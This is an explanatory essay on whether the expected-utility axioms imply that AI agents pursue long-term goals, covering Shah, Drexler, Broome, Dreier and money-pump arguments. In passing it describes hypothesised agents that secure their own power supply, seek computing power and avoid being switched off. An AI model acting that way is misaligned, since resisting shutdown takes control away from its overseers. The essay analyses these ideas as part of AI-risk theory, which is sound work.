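# Do the axioms of expected utility imply that agents pursue world-states, rewards or long-term goals?

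## What the expected-utility axioms say

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what will result. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights those numbers by how probable each outcome is under each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists model consumers and investors this way, philosophers treat the rule as a minimal standard of practical rationality, and writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict what machines much more capable than people would do.

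The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles, without assuming any numbers for how good the outcomes are. They proved that if those preferences satisfy four conditions, called the axioms, then numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its probability-weighted average is higher. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem.

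Some arguments about advanced AI start from this theorem and conclude that an agent will have long-term goals for the world. Whether the theorem supports this conclusion depends on its exact content, which is weaker than the words "utility" and "maximise" suggest.

### Preferences between lotteries

To prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. This is the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and most philosophers accept something like it. Many economists instead treat preference as only a disposition to choose. A ≿ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

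An outcome is whatever the agent's preferences are ultimately about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains the axioms using an apple, a banana and some chocolate, which can serve here as outcomes A, B and C. Suppose the agent likes the apple best and the chocolate least.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. For example, 0.7A + 0.3C is a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance of the chocolate. A banana for certain is also a lottery, with only one prize. Prizes can themselves be lotteries.

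### The four axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries.

1. Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L (or both).
2. Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≿ M ≿ N, there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
4. Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent may like an apple and a banana equally, but it may not find them impossible to compare. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, the axiom is almost trivial to satisfy, since an agent that has to act will end up taking one option or the other. If they are judgements, it is quite demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read versus two more people living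 to sixty, and it's hard to see why a rational person must already have a ranking of those.

Transitivity forbids cycles, such as preferring apple to banana, banana to chocolate and chocolate to apple. (The usual defence is that an agent with such a cycle will pay to trade its way round it and end up where it began.)

Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad. However bad an outcome is, the agent will accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest improvement. For example, people who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accept a small risk of death, though they often resist the idea of trading any risk of death for ten dollars.

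Independence is the strongest of the four axioms and the one that yields substantive predictions. Suppose two coins have the same weighting. The first pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. An agent that prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only in what heads pays. People regularly violate Independence, even though it seems harmless in this example. The economist Maurice Allais found the famous case in the 1950s, and one version of it uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Offered $2,400 for certain, or a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing, many people take the certain money. Offered a draw in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, or one in which 33 pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest, many of them switch and choose the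 larger prize. The second choice differs from the first only in that the same 66 tickets now pay nothing under both options, instead of $2,400. Under Independence, a change common to both options should not affect which of them is better.

The four axioms rely on a fifth assumption, Reduction, which Schwarz lists explicitly in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* but some presentations mention less prominently. Under Reduction, a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same final odds. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption, unless the suspense is counted as part of the outcome.

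### Building the utility function

The theorem itself fits in a sentence. An agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is the utility function, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery.

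One direction of the proof is short. If such numbers exist, the agent's preferences follow the order of the averages. Averages are real numbers, so any two can be compared and their order has no cycles. To prove the other direction, we construct the numbers from the preferences by a kind of measurement.

We can set u(A) = 1 for the apple and u(C) = 0 for the chocolate. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between the banana and a lottery over the apple and the chocolate, and vary the odds. The agent might take the lottery at a 99 per cent chance of the apple and the banana at a 1 per cent chance. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 0.7, the agent is indifferent between the banana and 0.7A + 0.3C. The expected utility of that lottery is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so we set u(B) = 0.7.

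So far the numbers only record an answer the agent has already given. They become useful when we can use them to predict a choice the agent hasn't yet been offered, such as one between the banana and an even chance of the apple or the chocolate. The lottery 0.5A + 0.5C has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the banana's 0.7, so the agent should take the banana.

If an agent prefers an apple (A) to chocolate (C) and is indifferent between a banana and the lottery 0.7A + 0.3C, the axioms imply that it prefers the banana to 0.5A + 0.5C. Each lottery can be treated as a draw from the same hundred tickets. Fifty tickets give an apple in both lotteries, and thirty give chocolate in both. The other twenty give an apple in the first lottery and chocolate in the second. Since the agent prefers apples to chocolate, it prefers the first lottery to the second by Independence. It is indifferent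 between the banana and the first lottery, so by Transitivity it prefers the banana to the second.

The same method works for lotteries with more prizes, such as 0.2A + 0.5B + 0.3C. The agent finds the banana just as good as 0.7A + 0.3C, so by Independence it finds the original lottery just as good as one with the banana replaced by 0.7A + 0.3C. By Reduction, it treats the result as a single lottery with a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 chance of an apple and a 0.45 chance of chocolate. Since the agent always prefers a higher chance of the apple, it ranks this lottery above the even draw and below the certain banana. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.55. In general, on this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best prize in a two-prize lottery that the agent finds just as good.

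The expected-utility result depends on preferences over lotteries. Completeness and Transitivity alone give a ranking of a finite set of outcomes, and any numbers in the right order represent that ranking. Comparing averages of these numbers is meaningless, because the result depends on which numbers we choose. Suppose four outcomes are labeled 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the middle two averages 3, and an even chance of the outer two averages 2.5. If we relabel the top outcome 10, the ranking stays the same, but the outer pair now has the higher average, 5. In a world without chance, then, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking. Shah makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* before raising a larger objection.

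### What the numbers mean

The values 1 and 0 for apple and chocolate were arbitrary. Using 5 and 1 instead would give the banana a utility of 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8 and leave every prediction unchanged. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

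So we can meaningfully say that the banana's utility lies seven tenths of the way from the chocolate's to the apple's, but not that one outcome has twice the utility of another. The axioms also don't let us compare utilities between agents. Two people may have the same preferences over every lottery even if one would be delighted with the top prize and the other would find it merely the least bad outcome.

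The theorem also does not show what motivates the agent. The banana's utility of 0.7 is derived from how the agent ranks it against lotteries, so it cannot explain that ranking without circularity. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, accordingly says that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. The theorem holds whether the agent chooses by explicit calculation, by habit, or by looking up its moves in a rulebook.

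Utility is also distinct from the things people commonly want more of, such as money. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of nothing and a 20 per cent chance of £1,000 pays £200 on average, but a cautious investor may still prefer a certain £100. Schwarz assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to nothing, £100 and £1,000. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.8, against 1 for the certain £100, so the investor maximises expected utility by turning down the higher average payout.

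Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences. His agent chooses between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every way the world might be. Walking without an umbrella, for example, yields a pleasant stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. From preferences over acts that obey a longer list of axioms, Savage derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, for instance, presumably thinks heads more likely. In 1965, Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction between acts, outcomes and ways the world might be. His agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it rains" and "I take the umbrella". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different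 ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. Jeffrey's scheme describes real decisions more naturally than Savage's, but the same preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities.

### Where the outcomes come from

All three theories take the objects of preference as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts with a set of outcomes, and none of the axioms restricts what that set may contain. As Grace (2021) writes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, rationality "doesn't say what 'things' you can want".

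Whether an agent obeys the axioms can depend on how the outcomes are described. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a fair coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", her preferences violate Independence. No utility function fits them, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which cannot be higher than both. But she cares about fairness, which those descriptions leave out. If the outcomes also include how the child got the treat, so that "Ben gets it by a fair toss" differs from "Ben gets it because his mother picked him", the same preferences no longer violate Independence. Schwarz concludes that one should check whether the outcomes specify everything that matters to an agent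 before deciding that it violates the axioms. The danger is that with fine enough descriptions, some utility function will fit any behaviour.

When an agent acts over time, like a robot carrying a cup of tea from the kitchen to a desk, several things could naturally count as the outcomes. The terms for them come largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by scoring what they do.

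A state, or world-state, is the way the world is at one time. For example, the cup is on the desk, half full, and the hall carpet is wet. A history is a whole course of events, including what the robot did. In one history, the robot hurries and spills half the tea on the carpet. In another, it sets out with half a cup, walks carefully, and finds a carpet that somebody else has already wet. Both histories end in the same state. An action-observation history is narrower and records only the robot's own actions and inputs. If the robot's camera points straight ahead, this history leaves out the tea on the carpet behind it.

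A policy determines what the robot does in every situation it could meet, such as slowing down when the cup is full or waiting when the door is shut. Reward is a number assigned to each step of the robot's interaction with its surroundings and used to train it. The designers might give 10 points for a delivered cup and subtract 1 for every step along the way.

Because doors can stick and people can walk into the hall, a policy gives the robot only a probability for each history. That probability is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the environment produces the step's observation, given everything so far, and the chance that the policy then selects the step's action. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over histories. Bowling and colleagues state the four axioms in this form, with histories as the outcomes. Levine also allows the outcomes to be entire trajectories,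 which are histories plus whatever the agent cannot see.

Suppose hurrying takes 4 steps and gets the cup to the desk with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the cup is broken on the floor after those 4 steps. Walking takes 7 steps and always gets the cup to the desk.

- By total reward, hurrying scores 10 − 4 = 6 when it works and −4 when it doesn't, an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4. Walking scores 10 − 7 = 3. An agent that ranks histories by total reward hurries.
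- An agent that cares only about the final state, and wants the cup on the desk, compares a chance of 0.8 with certainty. It walks.
- An agent with preferences over histories might simply like a brisk crossing of the hall, with or without tea at the end of it. It hurries, and no amount of broken crockery counts against its rationality.

Agents that pursue world-states, rewards or long-term goals can all satisfy the four axioms. They differ in the kind of thing they care about, which has to be specified before the axioms can be applied.

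Reward and utility are different, although both are numbers that agents are said to maximise. Reward is part of the training set-up, and Levine notes that an agent that has learned from a reward signal often does not adopt that signal as its effective utility function. The two also differ mathematically. A utility function over histories assigns one number to the whole course of events, and the four axioms don't guarantee that this number splits into scores for single steps, each depending only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom to guarantee this.

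### From the axioms to lasting goals

The inference from the axioms to a certain picture of advanced AI has three lines.

1. Capable agents obey the axioms, or come so close that nobody can exploit the difference.
2. Agents that obey the axioms maximise the expected value of some utility function.
3. So capable agents pursue lasting goals in the world.

Shah gives the usual reasoning for the first line. If an agent's choices depart from the theory, some other strategy beats the one it follows. People should not expect to catch a far more intelligent agent in such a mistake, because if they could see it, so could the agent. Yudkowsky likewise holds, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, that there are excellent reasons, beyond habit and mathematical convenience, to use expected utility when reasoning about sufficiently advanced AI. These arguments are not theorems. As Thornley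 argues in *There are no coherence theorems*, the claim that agents who violate the axioms can lose money for nothing needs substantive assumptions, which may be false.

The second line is the theorem, and nobody disputes it.

The argument goes wrong at line 3, for two reasons. First, the meaning of "maximise" shifts. In line 2 it means only that a list of numbers reproduces a set of preferences. Line 3 suggests the ordinary sense of trying to get as much of something as possible, with the effort, planning and ruthlessness that implies. Second, "some utility function" in line 2 leaves open what the outcomes are, while line 3 assumes they are lasting future conditions of the world. The mother with her coin obeys the axioms even though she cares about how a treat changes hands, and so does the robot that enjoys a brisk walk.

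To get from line 2 to line 3, then, the argument needs something like this in between:

2a. What capable agents care about is how the world turns out, and goes on being, after they have acted.

The expected-utility axioms don't imply that an agent has goals about the future without a further premise, which is sometimes stated explicitly. The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* draws its conclusion for an agent with "a consistent direction in which you are trying to steer the future". The axioms are good advice for such an agent about how to steer, but they are no evidence that a given agent has such a direction.

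Shah rejects the inference at this point, but only in the form that says intelligence alone lets one conclude that an agent is goal-directed, meaning that it behaves as people expect of something trying to bring about a result. He sets aside the separate claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems, which does not depend on the theorem. Grace agrees that obeying the axioms does not logically imply goal-directed behaviour, but she thinks this matters less than Shah's readers suppose. Real agents start with particular, partly conflicting preferences, and pressure to make those consistent might still push most of them to pursue goals more forcefully. If she is right, line 3 could be probable without following from the axioms, and the evidence for it would have to come from how agents acquire and revise their preferences.

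## Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Since the axioms place no limit on what an outcome may be, an outcome can include everything the agent did on the way. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this to show that any agent with a deterministic policy, which gives exactly one action for every situation the agent could meet, maximises the expected value of some utility function. So we can't infer that such an agent has goals just from knowing that it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

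### The construction

Write π for the policy. At each point in an action-observation history, π prescribes one action. Let H be the set of histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, given everything that came before. Then define

U(h) = 1 if the history h is in H, and U(h) = 0 if it isn't.

Because U takes only the values 0 and 1, the expected utility of a policy is the probability that it produces a history in H. An agent that follows π takes only the actions π prescribes, so its history lies in H whatever the environment does, and its expected utility is 1. No policy can score more than 1, so π maximises expected utility. Any policy with some chance of taking an action that π would not take scores less.

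Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it runs for three seconds and can either twitch or keep still each second, so there are eight possible sequences of actions. The utility function U gives 1 to the sequence with three twitches and 0 to the other seven. The score is the same whether the robot's camera shows an empty room or a spreading fire. Preferences that follow U satisfy all four axioms, and the robot acts on them perfectly.

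This is different from wanting to twitch. Suppose the robot has ten seconds and a fuse with an even chance of blowing after the first second, which would stop the robot for good. It could instead spend the first second closing a cover that keeps the fuse safe. If it twitches from the start, it gets either one twitch or ten, which is 5.5 on average. If it closes the cover, it gets nine for certain. A robot that maximised its expected number of twitches would therefore close the cover, and with more options it might also secure its power supply. The robot that only twitches leaves the cover open. U fits that behaviour too, because twitching from the start scores 1 whether or not the fuse blows, and closing the cover scores 0.

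The all-or-nothing scoring matters because the twitching robot would not maximise its utility function under Shah's own formula, which gives the agent a point for every step at which its action matches the policy's. Closing the cover loses one point and secures the other nine, while twitching from the start earns an average of 5.5. Shah says either formula works for the agent he had assumed, which nothing can stop.

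Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used an earlier form of the construction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. They took H to be the set of histories in which the agent behaves well, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history belonged to H. If H isn't empty, an agent that is optimal for this reward stays inside H with probability 1. They noted that this proves only that the function exists. Training an agent with it would also require a reward model that can represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly.

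Shah's U has the same limitation. We need the complete policy to write it down, so knowing that U exists doesn't help us predict anything the agent will do.

### Policies that toss coins

Leike and colleagues define a policy more broadly, as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The construction is weaker for these policies. Suppose the three-second robot tosses a fair coin each second to decide whether to twitch. Each of the eight sequences then has a probability of 1/8, so the robot scores 1/8 under the old U, while a robot that always twitches scores 1.

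No choice of U over these histories makes tossing the coin strictly better than not tossing it. The expected utility of a randomised policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't be higher than the highest of those. The coin-tossing robot therefore maximises expected utility only if all eight sequences are tied for best. Giving every history the same utility would make them tie, but it would also make every other policy optimal.

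We get a strict preference only if we count the coin toss as part of the outcome, as in Machina's example of the mother and her treat. "Toss the coin and act on the result" then becomes an action, the result becomes an observation, and the policy is deterministic again. We don't need to do this for a robot whose motors follow a list of random numbers drawn in advance, because the list already fixes every action.

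### What the theorem is useful for

All this can look like a trick with definitions. Shah gives two reasons to expect the result anyway.

People who think an advanced AI would be dangerous presumably think it would be just as dangerous in a world it could predict perfectly. There are no lotteries in such a world, so the theorem's axioms only require the AI to rank outcomes consistently. For example, if it picks A over B and B over C, it must also pick A over C. It is hard to believe that we could infer from this alone that the AI will take over the world.

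His other reason is that the theorem shortens the description of an agent's choices. N outcomes make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 outcomes make 499,500. Without any axioms, a full description has to list the agent's choice for every pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes is enough. Once we allow lotteries, the number of possible choices is infinite, so no list can cover them. The theorem reduces the description to 1,000 numbers, one for each outcome.

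The theorem lets us derive an agent's choices between lotteries from the utilities of the outcomes, but each outcome can have any utility, regardless of the others. Economists often get stronger predictions by adding conditions, such as that more money is always better, but those conditions don't come from the axioms. Shah thinks the worry about AI is mainly about which outcomes a machine would rank highest, which the theorem doesn't determine.

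When the outcomes are whole histories, even the short description is enormous. A robot that can take one of two actions and receive one of two observations each second has 4⁶⁰ possible histories in one minute, which is more than 10³⁶.

### Trivially rational agents

The engineer K. Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion without constructing a utility function. An agent visibly violates the axioms only if it makes choices that no utility function could fit, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists three kinds of agent that never make such choices.

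- One takes no actions at all, so it never makes a choice that could conflict with another.
- Another values all outcomes equally. It is indifferent between any two lotteries, which satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence at once. It can then do anything whatever without violating them.
- The last acts only once. It takes at least two choices to violate Independence in the way Allais described, and it takes three to go round a cycle of apple, banana and chocolate.

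Neither Drexler nor Shah thinks these agents have to be simple, which bears on the obvious objection that they are too simple to matter. Drexler's example is a program that translates texts and retains nothing from one text to the next. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve its translations at any level of ability, but they wouldn't give it a way to violate the axioms. Shah imagines an agent that can predict the future very accurately and knows how to bring about many kinds of results, but whose predictions don't influence its actions.

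Shah readily agrees that nobody would build his agent on purpose, but that is a claim about builders, not about the axioms. People do, however, build translation programs all the time.

### Splitting outcomes

Shah's U distinguishes between courses of events by what the agent did in them. Decision theorists had already spent years arguing about whether one may split outcomes this finely, a practice they call fine individuation or reindividuation.

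Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen that gives a good reason for distinguishing outcomes by what the host is left with. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. Offered a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. But offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a cycle, though the guest has done nothing wrong. If we count "the big apple, leaving the host an orange" and "the big apple, leaving the host the small one" as different outcomes, the choices fit an ordinary ranking.

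The trouble is that this works for every circle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the general recipe. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences now run, from best to worst:

A (when the alternative is B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (when the alternative is C).

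Since the recipe never mentions what A, B and C are, it can make any pattern of preferences transitive. Transitivity then forbids nothing.

The philosopher James Dreier concludes in *Rational preference* (1996) that nobody can reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. Suppose a shopper takes an apple over a banana, then a banana over chocolate, then chocolate over an apple. The shopper makes these choices at different times and turns down different things, so an apple now and an apple after a refusal may count as different outcomes. Dreier also thinks that "maximise expected utility" is odd advice, because people who violate the axioms have no utility function to maximise and people who obey them are already maximising one. In his view, the only useful advice is to obey the axioms. Shah read the paper after publishing his own argument and found nearly all of the technical content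 there.

### Whether a restriction can avoid values

John Broome had raised the problem a few years before Dreier. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argued against a view, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and reason only requires a person's preferences to fit together. He argued that if people may distinguish between outcomes however they like, then any preferences fit together, and reason requires nothing of them.

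His main example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. Maurice can escape this circle by counting staying at home as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

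Broome's remedy is to allow a split only where the difference between the outcomes makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another version, with the same effect, allows any split but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Under either version, Maurice keeps his split as long as cowardice really does make staying at home worse.

The restriction gives transitivity some content. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about the return on his shares. Yet he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. The other shares on offer don't change the return on Fiat shares, so under Broome's rule buying Fiat is the same outcome whatever the alternative, and Herb's preferences violate transitivity.

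But the rule gives that verdict only because we have already decided that Herb's hatred of a pairing is no reason to prefer anything, while Maurice's wish not to be a coward is. Filipović tests this with a variant in which Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after turning down a trip to see some. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse. That depends on whether Maurice may reasonably care about feeling silly, which is what we were trying to find out.

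So applying Broome's restriction requires a view about what is worth caring about. He wouldn't regard this as a failure, since he argued that consistency alone isn't enough. But it means that we can't derive goals from the axioms, even with his restriction added. Someone who used the restriction to predict a machine's behaviour would have to assume that the machine cares about the differences that matter and ignores the rest, which is already a large assumption about its values.

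Even then, the twitching robot might satisfy the rule. If a twitch makes nothing better or worse, the rule requires the robot to be indifferent between twitching and keeping still, so it may do either.

Dreier tried to find a test that brings in no outside values. We can ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between staying at home and the trip he turned down. If he does, his split is legitimate. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational. One sign that he cares would be that he prefers "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. No real choice could reveal this preference, because whenever mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down.

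Mamou objects that a person can fail this test and still make sense. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to her home, and she likes Rome even better. But when she could have stayed at home, being in Rome makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer staying at home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test, though her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Dreier could reply by testing every comparison of this kind, but the interview would be very long.

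The test has another problem when applied to machines. It relies on what the agent would say or what is going on inside it, rather than on its choices. It may be right to look at these things, but then they provide the evidence about the agent's goals, and the axioms add little.

Filipović would give up splitting altogether and accept that requirements like Transitivity hold in some domains and not in others. Transitivity might then apply to an investor comparing returns but not to a guest choosing fruit. Mamou takes the theory to assume that the description of a choice already includes everything the agent finds relevant, and so to provide no way of judging whether the description is a good one. On either view, someone has to decide what matters before applying the axioms.

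### What an agent would do in other situations

One reply to Shah is that he considers too little behaviour. Some utility function will always fit what an agent actually did, but many patterns should fit none if we also know what the agent would do in every other situation, including every other choice we could offer it. It is realistic to ask for this information about software, since engineers can rerun a program on whatever inputs they like.

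Shah partly concedes the point. He agrees that expected-utility maximisation is not an empty description when we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour. In that case, he accepts that his title may claim too much, since coherence may imply goal-directed behaviour in some sense. He would then claim only that coherence doesn't imply that AI is dangerous, and he thinks the argument would be much the same.

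He may have conceded more than he had to. Suppose we test a machine on Allais's two choices, and it takes the certain $2,400 in one and the 33 tickets for $2,500 in the other. If the outcomes are sums of money, no utility function fits. But if an outcome also includes which button the machine pressed, and in answer to which offer, Shah's U fits as well as ever, with 1 for the histories containing those presses and 0 for the rest. The same goes for any other offers we add, because U is defined for every history and π scores 1 in every environment. Counterfactual behaviour can only count against the machine if we hold the outcomes fixed from one choice to the next, and treat the way it got them as irrelevant. (The construction would also generally fail if utility could depend only on the state of the world, but the axioms don't say that either.)

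In practice we often know enough to hold the outcomes fixed. A bacterium looking for food has limited energy, and if we assume that food and energy are what matter, the theory makes predictions about how it swims that could turn out to be wrong. Shah accepts this, but he rejects arguments that assume only that an AI system is intelligent. Such arguments give us no particular system to test and no way to tell what the system treats as a resource.

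### Shorter descriptions

Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound, but thinks it misses a connection between utility functions and goals. Some utility function fits the twitching robot's behaviour, but nobody would use it to predict that behaviour. He proposes that a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict what it does.

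There are two ways to measure efficiency. One is the time and effort a prediction takes. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it's much quicker to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. The other is the length of the shortest computer program that makes the predictions. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough. It would take a far longer program, with no better predictions, to model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that some utility function scores highest.

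This gives the right answer for the twitching robot, and it explains why Shah's U seems like cheating. U contains the whole policy, so using it to describe the agent doesn't make the description any shorter. The lengths depend on the programming language, but for any two languages they differ by at most a fixed number of characters. That difference hardly matters when one description is far shorter than the other, but it can change which is shorter when the lengths are close.

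The measure based on effort has a problem, because the easiest way for us to think of a system depends partly on how little we know. Shah points out that people without technical training often find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, and they would be wrong to fear that it will take over the world. A defender can answer that the definition is meant to include harmless things, such as mice, and that a system is more dangerous if our best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. That seems reasonable, but then most of the danger comes from the power, and we still have to find out how powerful a system is.

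Program length doesn't depend on the observer in this way, but it is hard to use for an AI that hasn't been built. We would need to know a good deal about the AI's behaviour to tell whether a utility function describes it best, and by then we could ask directly whether it will deceive people or gather resources.

The table for an arbitrary policy would need an entry for each history, and no physical device could store it for a robot that runs for even a few minutes. Any agent that people can build must therefore have a much shorter description, but that description need not be a utility function. The twitching robot, for example, can be described by the instruction "twitch", which is one of the shortest descriptions there is.

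Fernandez also believes that an expected-utility maximiser, or something close to it, will be the best model of most systems more intelligent than we are. He expects such systems to seek computing power and to avoid being switched off. The step from his definition to a worry about AI depends mostly on this belief, which the definition doesn't support. Shah sees no conflict between Fernandez's view and his own argument. He wanted people to base their case on goal-directedness instead of utility, and Fernandez does so.

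### Starting from an agent with goals

Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Shah that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, and that it is important to correct anyone who thinks it does. But she doubts that Yudkowsky, whom Shah was criticising, ever thought so. On her reading, Yudkowsky started with agents that have goals and claimed that expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for those agents.

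On this reading, the twitching robot is not a counterexample, because the argument was never about agents like it. But the argument then no longer supports the step from capable agents to agents with goals. Shah similarly says that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think. Shah thinks it hardly matters what Yudkowsky meant, since readers come away with the stronger claim.

Kosoy herself doesn't think the theorem implies much even about agents with goals, as long as their utility functions can be anything at all. She takes this as a reason to look for better assumptions from which to study goal-directed behaviour, rather than to stop studying it.

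Kosoy expects agents with goals for a reason unrelated to the axioms. She argues that humanity will need systems that can make sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world to protect itself from dangerous AI, and that the ability to make such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah disagrees with the last claim, because Google Maps plans routes without seeking anything for itself, and a more capable planner might likewise produce plans for people to carry out. Kosoy answers that Google Maps works within a model of the world that its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own. Once it has a good enough model, she thinks, it will see that resources are useful for almost anything. Kosoy and Shah disagree about which planners people can build, and a 2026 exchange under Shah's post was about what training produces. The axioms don't favour either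 side in either dispute.

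## Whether violating the axioms costs an agent anything

The argument from the axioms to lasting goals depends on the assumption that capable agents obey, or nearly obey, the axioms. People often don't, so we need a reason to expect that machines will. The usual reason is that an agent that violates the axioms will lose something it values. Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. They usually illustrate it with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus a payment.

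### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and one cent, and it accepts because it prefers the cherry. For another cent it swaps the cherry for a banana, and for a third cent it swaps the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but three cents less, and the trader can repeat the same trades.

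Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions. His reason, given in *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), was that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is open to exploitation. By this he means that it can lose resources without any benefit that it values enough to make up for the loss. His simplest example is a circular preference like the one about fruit.

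An agent with circular preferences can lose time or money even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time in taxis. Yudkowsky's own example is a diner who pays a penny to exchange a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion, and finally swaps the onion for mushroom. The diner's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in one respect and worse in none, in this case keeping the first slice.

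An agent can also lose by trading at inconsistent rates. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to Independence with a version of Allais's choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a switch selects between the certain $1 million and the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and a coin toss decides whether the player gets to play. The switch starts at $1 million. Before the toss, the player's overall chances are 50 per cent for $1 million or 45 per cent for $5 million, so the player pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble.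 If the player wins the toss, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to switch back. If they lose, they get no prize and have still spent the first penny. In both cases, they would have had the same prize and more money if they had left the switch alone.

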